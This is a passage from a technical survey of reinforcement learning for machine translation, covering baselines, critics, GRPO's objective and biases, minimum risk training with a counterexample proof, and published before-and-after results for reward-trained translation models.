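If the sample under evaluation is part of the mean, the baseline depends on it, which breaks the condition in the proof. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this. For $G$ samples with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the baseline for sample $i$ is the mean reward of the others:

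$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

Ahmadian and colleagues call this a much more effective baseline than the running average because it is specific to the input and the current model. Each sample is used both as a training example and as part of the baseline for the other samples.

The ordinary group mean turns out to be almost as good. Write $\mu$ for the mean of all $G$ rewards. Their sum is $r_i+(G-1)\,b_i$, so

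$$r_i-\mu=r_i-\frac{r_i+(G-1)\,b_i}{G}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

Including the sample in its own baseline therefore shrinks every advantage and the expected gradient by the same factor, without changing the gradient's direction. The factor is 0.5 for two samples, 0.75 for four and 0.98 for 64, and a higher learning rate makes up for the smaller gradient. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* derives this equivalence, as do Bay and Yearick (2026) in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

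### What a critic adds

With any of these baselines, REINFORCE still evaluates a token by the single continuation sampled after it. Bahdanau and colleagues instead trained a critic, a second network that estimates the value of every possible next token. The update can then sum over the whole vocabulary, so when the model samples "little", it also learns from the critic's estimate for "small".

The critic's target is also noisy if it is the final score of each sampled sentence, and the variance grows quickly with the number of remaining steps. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore used temporal-difference learning, in which the target is the critic's own prediction one step later. In the example, the target for "is" after "the house" is then 0.657, the average value of what can follow, whereas the final score would be 0.6 in most samples and 1.0 in a few.

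The critic reduces noise but introduces bias. Suppose it wrongly gives "small" a value of 0.5 instead of 1.0. The predicted average after "the house is" is then 0.586, so "small" appears to be below average and every update makes it less probable. Averaging over many samples cancels out noise, but not this error. Bahdanau and colleagues had a related problem. Their critic sometimes gave very high values to tokens that the model almost never sampled, because the critic had little data to correct those values. They added a penalty that pulls the predictions for all tokens towards their mean, and found that training did not converge without it.

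The policy and the critic are also each trained on the other's output, which can create a feedback loop. To counter this, Bahdanau and colleagues sampled the training translations from a delayed copy of the policy, whose parameters gradually follow those of the original. They also computed the critic's targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic, because temporal-difference learning with a neural network can diverge. Training failed when this copy was updated as quickly as the original. They also gave the critic the reference translation as input, a kind of information that is unavailable in most reinforcement learning problems. They could do this because the critic is not used after training.

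A critic can also serve only as a baseline, with the real score still providing the reward. If the critic's prediction does not depend on the token being evaluated, its errors then add variance but no bias. In the 2016 experiments, this method scored slightly higher than the full actor-critic method on a small German–English data set, with 22.2 BLEU against 21.7 using greedy decoding. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that noisy gradients had helped there by preventing overfitting. On the much larger English–French data set, with maximum likelihood mixed into both methods, the baseline method scored lower, with 29.8 against 30.9. Neither low variance nor low bias was clearly better for those models.

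For large pretrained models, Ahmadian and colleagues argue that variance is much less of a problem, because the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. They tested this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that trains a critic alongside the policy. Its setting $\lambda$ determines how much the advantage relies on the critic's predictions instead of the actual reward. At $\lambda=1$ it uses the actual reward, and the critic is only a baseline. On a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the training reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, so the reduction in variance was not worth the added bias. The experiment did not involve translation, but a pretrained translation model has similarly concentrated probabilities. Another drawback of critics is memory use, since PPO typically keeps up to four models loaded: the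 policy, a reference copy, the critic and the reward model.

### The GRPO objective

Group relative policy optimization takes over most of PPO but replaces the critic with the mean of a group. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematical problems. For each source sentence $x$, the current model, with its parameters frozen as $\theta_{\text{old}}$, samples $G$ translations $y_1,\dots,y_G$. Training then maximises

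$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $A_i=(r_i-\mu)/\sigma$ is the advantage, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is the same for every token of translation $i$.
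- $\rho_{i,t}=\dfrac{p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t},x)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t},x)}$ is the token's probability now divided by its probability at the time of sampling.
- $\text{clip}$ replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range.
- $D_{i,t}$ measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from, and $\beta$ is the weight of this penalty.

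Suppose the four samples in a group are A, A, A and C, the most likely combination in the example. Their rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.5, so the deviations are 0.1 for each A and −0.3 for C. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{(3\times0.01+0.09)/4}=0.173$, gives advantages of about 0.58 for each A and −1.73 for C. The update therefore weights the one bad translation three times as heavily as each of the others, in the opposite direction.

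B is not in this group, and its logit does not change, because each sample in the group shifts it in proportion to that sample's advantage and the advantages sum to zero. This is an improvement on REINFORCE without a baseline, in which every sample of A lowered B's logit. B still loses probability as A gains it, falling from 0.100 to 0.082 with a step of size 1 and no division by length. The chance that a group of four contains no B is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so most groups contain no evidence that a better translation exists.

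If all four samples are A, every deviation is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero, so all advantages are zero. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* points out that only the penalty term then has a gradient. The same happens if all four are B, even though B is perfect. In the example, all samples are identical 14% of the time for groups of four and 46% of the time for groups of two. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation* used groups of four and sampled at a temperature of 1.8, which makes the samples more varied.

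Equal rewards are much more common when answers are scored only as right or wrong than when translations get graded scores, which rarely tie unless the translations are identical. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ answers get the same score with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to about 215,000 mathematics problems with known success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight answers would give no signal.

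Some systems discard groups that give no signal and sample others to replace them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, showed that the remaining groups are not representative. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a problem. A group of eight attempts is kept only if it contains at least one success and one failure, and the average success rate within such groups is 17.6%. The baseline is therefore too high for hard problems and too low for easy ones. Yang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for graded rewards, but they do not claim that the group mean is biased before selection. The discarded groups would have contributed a gradient of zero, so dropping them leaves the sum over all groups unchanged. Selection matters when other sentences replace the discarded ones, because this changes how much influence each sentence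 has.

### Clipping

When several updates use the same batch, the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ corrects for the change in the model since sampling, and clipping limits how much the batch can change the model. A common choice for $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage and its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.61, the ratio is 1.22. The minimum then selects the clipped term, which is constant, so the token no longer contributes a gradient. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient remains, so later updates can correct the change.

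Clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability, which favours common tokens. A probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

On the first update after sampling, the two models are identical and every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue and summarization experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and PPO learned about equally well without it.

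*Mending the Holes* replaces the token ratios with the ratio of whole-sentence probabilities. This makes clipping much stricter for long sentences. In the earlier example, where 20 tokens each became 1% more probable, the sentence ratio of 1.22 is high enough for clipping to stop the update, although each token ratio is only 1.01. This objective also does not divide by sentence length.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

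The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. GRPO estimates it token by token. With $u=p_{\text{ref}}/p_\theta$, the probability of the sampled token under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one, the estimate is

$$D=u-\log u-1$$

This is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. It is also correct on average. For tokens sampled from the current model, the mean of $u$ is $\sum p_\theta\cdot p_{\text{ref}}/p_\theta=1$, so $u-1$ averages to zero, and the mean of $-\log u$ is the KL divergence.

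If the probability of a sampled token has doubled since the start of training, $u$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 0.19. With *DeepSeekMath*'s weight of 0.04, the penalty is 0.008, compared with an advantage of 0.58 in the group in the worked example. The penalty is weak at first and matters mainly when the model has changed a lot since the start of training, or when the advantages are zero.

The penalty is meant to keep the model where the reward is reliable. A learned scorer is trained on certain kinds of text, and a policy that drifts away from them may produce bad outputs that score well. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because the text loses coherence without it. They subtract it from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, which keeps it out of the advantages.

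Many recent systems for mathematical reasoning leave out the penalty, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* justifies this on the grounds that a program that checks the final answer stays accurate however far the model drifts. This argument does not apply to translation when the reward is a neural metric. *Mending the Holes* kept the penalty with a weight of 0.01. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation* used a weight of 0.04 but updated the reference model every 16 steps, which limits how fast the model changes but not how much it can change in total.

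### Biases from dividing by length and by standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation, like dividing by length, is not part of the gradient of expected reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that both divisions distort training.

Dividing by length spreads a sentence's advantage over its tokens. If two bad translations of 10 and 30 tokens each have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.1 in the short one and only −0.033 in the long one. Long bad translations are therefore penalized less per token, while short good translations are rewarded more per token. To test this explanation, the paper trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a version without either division. With GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this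 growth, and wrong answers in particular became much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. The effect is probably weaker in translation, where the source sentence limits how long a plausible output can be, unless the model writes out its reasoning first.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between scores. A group with rewards of 0.600, 0.600, 0.600 and 0.596 has the same advantages as the worked group with 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. With a neural metric, a gap of 0.004 may well be an error of the metric, yet it affects the update as much as a gap of 0.4. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples, the better one gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, regardless of the gap.

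This changes the direction of the gradient as well as its size. In the three-sentence example, the exact gradient pushes the logits of A and B up equally. With groups of two and division by the standard deviation, the average push is 0.12 for A and 0.09 for B, because B's large lead over C now counts no more than A's smaller lead over C.

Bay and Yearick show that when rewards are only right or wrong, the size of the GRPO update is proportional to the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, whereas without dividing by $\sigma$ it is proportional to $\sigma^2$. The division therefore raises the weight of a problem with one correct answer in eight from 44% to 66% of the weight of a problem with four in eight. In large groups, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the problems instead of the average success rate $p$. On the collection of mathematics problems, the division raised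 the share of the gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Whether this is a defect depends on the aim. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial problems, each with one adjustable parameter, GRPO made progress on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled. In translation, the extra weight would go to sentences whose samples have similar scores. These include difficult sentences, where small gains are valuable, and easy ones, where the remaining differences are noise.

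The practical difference may be small in short training runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Accuracy was 52.6% with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO. The average gain of about 1 point was smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

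## Minimum risk training and the proof that it optimises a different objective

Minimum risk training (MRT) predates GRPO. Both compare several sampled translations of the same sentence, but MRT builds the comparison into the objective instead of subtracting a baseline. "Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss. Researchers had used MRT in statistical translation systems for years before *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2015) applied it to neural ones.

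### Renormalising over a sampled set

For each source sentence, the model samples a set $S$ of $k$ translations. The method then treats these as the only possible translations and rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one:

$$Q(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Training minimises the expected loss under $Q$, where the loss is, for example, one minus the BLEU score. This is the same as maximising the expected reward

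$$\tilde R(\theta,S)=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,r(y)$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much a translation's weight depends on its probability under the model. Sentence probabilities are products of many factors, so they differ enormously. Suppose two translations have log-probabilities of −10 and −30. With $\alpha=1$, the first gets almost 500 million times the weight of the second, so comparing them has practically no effect on training. With $\alpha=0.005$, the ratio is $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11, and the weights are 0.525 and 0.475.

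### Results from 2015 onwards

Shen and colleagues started from a recurrent encoder-decoder trained by maximum likelihood and used smoothed sentence-level BLEU as the reward. They sampled 100 translations per sentence, removed duplicates and always added the reference. On Chinese–English validation data, BLEU depended heavily on $\alpha$. A value of 0.1 lowered BLEU sharply, 0.005 raised it clearly, and 0.0001 gave lower scores than 0.005.

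With $\alpha=0.005$, BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese–English test sets, for example from 33.7 to 40.9 on the 2003 set. The gains were much smaller for English to French (29.9 to 31.3) and English to German (16.5 to 18.0). Shen and colleagues suggested that this was because the Chinese data had four references per sentence instead of one, and because Chinese is less closely related to English. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred the MRT version in 54% of cases and the maximum likelihood version in 22%. For the other, the figures were 53% and 25%.

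Training on a metric did not always give the best result on that metric. When Shen and colleagues trained on TER, an edit-distance score for which lower is better, the validation TER was 53.8, slightly worse than the 53.5 from training on BLEU. They thought this might be because the reward scores single sentences while the evaluation scores a whole test set.

Neubig (2016), in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, kept $\alpha$ at 0.005 but reduced the sample to 20 translations, and both values became common. The results are also a reason for caution about early gains. On Japanese to English, MRT raised one model from 22.9 to 25.7 BLEU. But the original model's output was 10% shorter than the references, and rewarding longer output during beam search raised its score to 24.7, which achieved about two thirds of the gain without any new training.

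Later gains over stronger models were smaller. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, combined a risk objective with the ordinary loss and gained 0.6 BLEU on German to English. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, gained 0.5 on the same task with a Transformer and only four samples per sentence. MRT was nevertheless the best of the existing methods tested in *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (2022), ahead of REINFORCE and PPO, though on average it scored 1 BLEU point below the paper's own algorithm.

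MRT is now rare in work on large language models, though Phan, Abebe and colleagues (2026) used it in *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation* to train a 7-billion-parameter model to convert outage reports into a standard format. Accuracy rose from 16% to 69%, but they compared the result only with the untrained model, so ordinary fine-tuning might have done as well.

### The baseline inside the gradient

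To find the gradient, take the logarithm of $Q(y)$, which is $\alpha\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ minus the logarithm of the denominator. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla Q(y)=\alpha\,Q(y)\Big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\sum_{y'\in S}Q(y')\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\Big]$$

Now multiply by $r(y)$ and add up over the set. In the second term, the sum over $y$ is the mean reward under $Q$, written $\bar r_Q=\sum_{y\in S} Q(y)\,r(y)$. Collecting terms gives

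$$\nabla\tilde R=\alpha\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r_Q\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The renormalisation introduces a baseline, $\bar r_Q$. For the set {A, C} from the three-sentence example, with $\alpha=1$, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 and the mean reward $\bar r_Q$ is 0.467, so A's logit rises by 0.089 and C's falls by 0.089. B's logit does not change, as in the GRPO example.

Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same form. They concluded that MRT is a special case of REINFORCE in which the baseline is the mean loss and $\alpha$ is part of the learning rate. But the mean in their formula is taken under $Q$, whereas REINFORCE averages over translations drawn from the model. REINFORCE counts each translation as often as the model samples it. MRT then multiplies by $Q$, which depends on the model's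 probabilities a second time. Choshen and colleagues disputed the claim and proved that the two methods can lead to different results. (They call the renormalised method "contrastive MRT", because some papers use "MRT" for REINFORCE applied to a loss.)

### The counterexample

Their proof uses a model with three possible outputs and one adjustable parameter $t$, which lies between 0 and 0.5:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
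|---|---|---|
| a | $t$ | 1 |
| b | $2t^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1-t-2t^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is $t+0.5\,(1-t-2t^2)=0.5+0.5t-t^2$. Its slope, $0.5-2t$, is zero at $t=0.25$, where the expected reward is highest. Raising $t$ further makes a more probable, but it also makes the worthless output b more probable, which lowers the expected reward by more than a raises it.

Now apply MRT with two samples and $\alpha=1$. For a pair $y_1,y_2$, the gradient simplifies to

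$$Q(y_1)\,Q(y_2)\,\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log p(y_1)-\nabla\log p(y_2)\big)$$

Two identical samples give a zero gradient. Choshen and colleagues averaged the gradient over all possible pairs and found that it is positive for $t$ below about 0.295 and negative above. With small enough steps, MRT therefore settles near 0.295 from any starting point above zero. The average of $\tilde R$ over all samples peaks at about 0.32. The two values differ because MRT ignores how $t$ affects which pairs the model samples, so it maximises neither the expected reward nor the average of its own sampled objective.

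The pairs show where the error comes from. The next table gives the contribution of each pair to the average gradient at $t=0.25$, first with both outputs weighted equally and then with the MRT weights:

| Pair | Chance of sampling it | Contribution, equal weights | Contribution, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 6.3% | −0.0625 | −0.0556 |
| a and c | 31.3% | +0.2813 | +0.2296 |
| b and c | 15.6% | −0.2188 | −0.1215 |
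| Sum | | 0 | +0.0525 |

When the pairs are weighted equally, their contributions cancel, as they should at the best setting. The product $Q(y_1)\,Q(y_2)$ is largest when the two outputs are equally probable. Output c is five times as probable as b, so the pair they form loses 44% of its contribution, which pushes $t$ down. The pair that pushes $t$ up loses only 18%, so $t$ keeps rising.

### How far the proof reaches

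The proof shows that MRT with $\alpha=1$ need not maximise expected reward, but the loss of reward in its example is small. The expected reward is 0.5605 at $t=0.295$ and 0.5625 at the best setting. Choshen and colleagues add that a different choice of parameter could put the two points arbitrarily far apart. This would change the distance between the parameter values but not the output probabilities at either point, so the loss of reward would still be 0.002. Another example could have a larger loss.

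The example also needs outputs that push a shared parameter in opposite directions. If each translation $y$ had its own logit, every sample set would change that logit by $\alpha\,Q(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r_Q)$, which is never negative for the best translation. MRT and expected reward would then have the same ideal policy, which always produces the best translation. Real networks share parameters among all outputs, so conflicts like the one between a and b occur in practice.

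The choice of $\alpha$ matters more, since few translation systems used a value of 1. The following argument is a derivation from the gradient formula, not a result in Choshen and colleagues' paper. Keep all $k$ samples, including duplicates, and let $\alpha$ approach zero. Every weight $Q$ then approaches $1/k$, and $\bar r_Q$ approaches the ordinary mean reward $\mu$. The gradient itself shrinks to zero, but dividing it by $\alpha$, which a higher learning rate can do, leaves

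$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla\tilde R\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\mu)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

This is REINFORCE with the group-mean baseline that GRPO also uses, so its gradient estimate points in the correct direction on average. In the counterexample, the average estimate becomes $0.25-t$, which is half the exact slope and is zero at the best setting, $t=0.25$. At the usual $\alpha=0.005$, MRT with two samples settles within about two millionths of that value.

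Sakaguchi and colleagues were nearly right for small $\alpha$ with duplicates kept. The bias will be larger for real sentences, because their log-probabilities vary more than those of a, b and c, but weights of 0.525 and 0.475 are still close to equal. The formula may also explain part of the drop that Shen and colleagues saw at $\alpha=0.0001$. The gradient there is 50 times smaller than at $\alpha=0.005$, so the model may have learned more slowly.

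### Removing duplicates and adding the reference

The derivation does not cover Shen and colleagues' own version, which removed duplicates and added the reference. In a large sample, a translation with probability $p$ appears about $kp$ times. If the duplicates stay, its total weight is proportional to $p\cdot p^{\alpha}$. If they are removed, it is proportional to $p^{\alpha}$ alone. The exact gradient requires a weight of $p$:

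| | Duplicates kept | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$ | $p^2$: too much weight on likely translations | $p$: correct if the set contains every possible translation |
| $\alpha$ near 0 | $p$: correct on average for any $k$ | equal weight for every translation in the set |

With duplicates removed and a small $\alpha$, the method is biased towards rare translations, which can help. Twenty samples from the three-sentence example include the perfect translation B 88% of the time. If all three translations are in the set and have equal weights, the mean reward is 0.6, so the update pushes only B up, whereas the exact gradient pushes A and B up equally. Choshen and colleagues likewise expected the extra weight on improbable outputs to speed up learning, although removing duplicates made little difference in their simulations. Removing duplicates rarely matters for long sentences,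 because two samples are seldom identical unless the model is very confident.

*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) shows how to remove duplicates without introducing bias. It weights each output by the probability that it was drawn first, given the final set. For the set {A, C}, the probability of drawing A then C is 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45, and the probability of drawing C then A is 0.3 × 0.6/0.7 = 0.257, so A gets a weight of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.257) = 0.64. MRT would give A a weight of 0.67 with $\alpha=1$ and 0.50 with $\alpha=0.005$. The baseline needs a similar correction, because samples drawn without replacement are not independent.

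Adding the reference to the set of samples has a stronger effect. Suppose 20 samples have an average score of 0.30 and the reference scores 1. With equal weights the mean is 0.333, so a sample must now score above 0.333 to become more probable. The reference has an advantage of 0.667, so each update is partly supervised training, even when the model would almost never have produced the reference. Adding the reference also guarantees that the set contains a good translation, which sampling alone does not.

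Edunov and colleagues found that including the reference among the candidates can also destabilise training. The model learned to give low probabilities to nearly all outputs and only slightly higher ones to the reference, which ruined the candidates it generated for later updates. This can happen because $Q$ depends only on the relative probabilities within the set. If every candidate becomes less probable but the reference's probability falls less than the others', $\tilde R$ improves while probability moves to unscored sentences outside the set. Edunov and colleagues therefore left the reference out, as did Wang and Sennrich, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer.

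## Before-and-after comparisons of translation quality

The simplest test of a training method is to score a model's translations, train the model, and score it again. Most papers on reinforcement learning for translation rely on such comparisons, but a higher score after training can have several causes. The test metric may be closely related to the reward and share its errors. Training also exposes the model to new text, and ordinary fine-tuning on that text might have helped as much. Researchers often save several versions of a model during training and report the best one, which hides any later decline. Some studies include enough extra results to estimate how much these effects matter.

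### Rewards that use a reference

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained two of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 base models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The training data were 13,130 Chinese–English examples from earlier WMT test sets. Training used GRPO with eight samples per source sentence and no KL penalty. The model was prompted to write its reasoning and then the translation, each between its own markers. An output in the wrong format received a reward of −3. An output in the right format received 1 plus a quality score, which was BLEU, CometKiwi or the sum of the two.

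The table gives the results for the larger model. XCOMET is a learned metric that was not part of any reward.

| Reward | English to Chinese: BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET | Chinese to English: BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 | 18.2 | 68.3 | 85.0 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 23.6 | 65.4 | 82.1 |
| CometKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 |
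| Sum of both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 | 24.0 | 70.8 | 86.2 |

Training on each metric raised that metric's score, sometimes at the expense of the others. Training on BLEU lowered both learned metrics by almost 3 points for Chinese to English. Training on CometKiwi lowered BLEU by 8 points for English to Chinese, while XCOMET rose by almost 10. XCOMET is a weak check on that model because it comes from the same research group as CometKiwi and was trained on similar human ratings. The scores alone can't show whether the translations became better but more freely worded, or only better suited to this family of metrics. The summed reward is more convincing because it raised all three scores in both translation directions and produced slightly higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone.

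Much of the improvement did not require reinforcement learning. A base model has to learn to respond with a translation, and fine-tuning on reference translations teaches that too. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on parallel text, its XCOMET score for English to Chinese rose from 69.8 to 74.3. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning reached 76.0, so fine-tuning achieved nearly three quarters of the gain. Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage for English to Japanese, which was not in the training data, scoring 68.8 against 65.4 for fine-tuning.

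He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-T1*, used COMET with a reference both as the reward and as the test metric. They started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and collected 2,000 sentence pairs in six languages. To each pair they added written reasoning based on strategies that human translators use, such as translating a draft back into the source language to find errors. After fine-tuning on these examples, they applied REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE, with 16 samples per sentence. The table shows average COMET scores on a scale where negative values are possible:

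| Model | Languages in the training data | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base model, no further training | 0.602 | 0.507 |
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 0.493 | 0.270 |
| Fine-tuned on translations only | 0.623 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning and translations | 0.525 | 0.345 |
| Final model after reinforcement learning | 0.626 | 0.521 |

The final model scored 0.10 higher than the model fine-tuned on reasoning for the trained languages and 0.18 higher for the others, but only 0.003 and 0.013 higher than the model with plain fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly recovered the quality lost in fine-tuning on written reasoning, even though it trained on the same metric used for testing. The exception was literary text from English to Chinese, where the final model scored 0.322 and plain fine-tuning scored 0.179. From Chinese to English, the two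 scores were almost equal.

### Rewards from the source alone

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* applied GRPO to versions of NLLB-200, Meta's encoder-decoder model for about 200 languages, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Training used about 1,000 English sentences and updated only a small set of added parameters. The reward averaged CometKiwi and a similarity score from LaBSE, a network that maps sentences with the same meaning to similar vectors whatever their language. The main test score was chrF++, which counts the runs of characters, words and word pairs that a translation shares with the reference. Because chrF++ works so differently from the reward, a gain is less likely to come from an error common to both.

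chrF++ rose in all 13 target languages for both model sizes. The largest gain was 5.03 points, for the larger model translating into Traditional Chinese, but its median gain was 1.13, and Yoruba and Belarusian gained only 0.12 and 0.14. The result for Traditional Chinese is also hard to interpret. NLLB-200 confuses Traditional with Simplified characters, and the untrained model scored only 14.5, so part of the gain may come from using the right script.

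The paper's own rank correlations between starting score and gain are positive, contrary to its argument that gains are largest where the model was weakest. Across all 13 languages, the correlation is +0.28, which is not statistically significant. Without Traditional Chinese it is +0.67, so the languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. Swahili started highest, at 59.0, and gained 2.30.

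Readers may also not notice small gains. Annotators compared 50 pairs of translations per language without knowing which model had produced them. For Traditional Chinese, they preferred the trained 600-million-parameter model in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where the gains were 0.4 to 2 points, they showed no significant preference, though a modest preference might not be detectable with only 50 pairs.

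The paper also reports fine-tuning the smaller model on the same sentences with their reference translations. Averaged over the 13 languages, chrF++ rose by 1.1 points after one pass and by 2.1 after three. It rose by 1.7 with GRPO, which also made three passes but never used the references. These figures are approximate because the paper gives two different gains for the smaller model on Traditional Chinese, 3.94 and 5.07.

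In a longer run on English news, the Tibetan model improved at first, but its chrF++ had fallen below 2 by the end of 10,000 steps. The paper attributes this drop to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnified tiny differences once the samples' rewards were nearly equal. The reported Tibetan result comes from the best checkpoint rather than the last one. Choosing that checkpoint by chrF++ would require some reference translations, even though the training does not.

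Round-trip translation provides a reward without a learned metric. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, NLLB-200 translates an English sentence into another language and back, and the reward is the chrF++ score of the result against the original sentence. The updates train the second step, but the same network translates in both directions, so the first step can improve too. Training used 6,000 English sentences for each of six languages: Central Aymara, Wolof, Dyula, Friulian, Bhojpuri and Russian.

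The next table gives the average chrF++ for translation out of English. The averages for the untrained models were recalculated from the scores for each language, because the averages printed in the paper do not match those scores.

| Training | 600 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 35.5 |
| Round trips with cross-entropy loss | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Round trips with GRPO | 36.5 | 38.2 |
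| Back-translation | 36.2 | 38.4 |

GRPO improved the smaller model by 3.0 points, while training on the same round trips with ordinary cross-entropy improved it by 1.7. Back-translation, in which the model translates target-language text into English to create artificial training pairs, did about as well as GRPO. GRPO scored higher for Dyula (22.5 against 20.1 with the smaller model), and back-translation scored higher for Bhojpuri (45.4 against 44.0). The choice between them may therefore depend on whether the developers have text in the target language.

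A round-trip reward checks only the final English sentence, so the translation in the middle could be unnatural as long as the model can reverse it. The paper tested for this with separate language models for each target language. These gave the translations a higher probability after training in five of the six languages, all except Bhojpuri.

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* lists *MERIT* among the applications of GRPO to translation, but *MERIT* uses GRPO to train a quality scorer rather than the translation model. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model for predicting the quality scores that experts had given to translations from five Southeast Asian languages into Chinese. An exact match earned 2, a prediction within 10 points earned 1, and anything else earned nothing. The scorer then selected 9,126 of 40,000 training pairs, and ordinary fine-tuning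 on those pairs produced the translation model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average of BLEU and chrF was 18.2, compared with 15.5 after fine-tuning on all the pairs. This result is evidence for careful data selection, but it does not test policy gradients as a way to train a translator.

### Language models as judges

Metrics such as CometKiwi are less reliable for literature, where a good translation may depart far from the source's wording. In *DeepTrans*, Wang, Meng and Zhou (2026) therefore used a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, as the judge. They trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters to translate English literary sentences, mostly with metaphors or similes, into Chinese. The judge scored each translation from 0 to 100 without a reference translation, and scored the model's written reasoning from 0 to 2. The reward was the translation score plus 20 times the reasoning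 score, or zero if the output was in the wrong format.

Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on 4,000 general sentences with reasoning and translations from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o and CometKiwi scored the results:

| Model | GPT-4o, general quality | GPT-4o, literary quality | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.5 | 66.2 | 70.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 85.1 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
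| After fine-tuning and GRPO | 88.8 | 75.4 | 71.8 |
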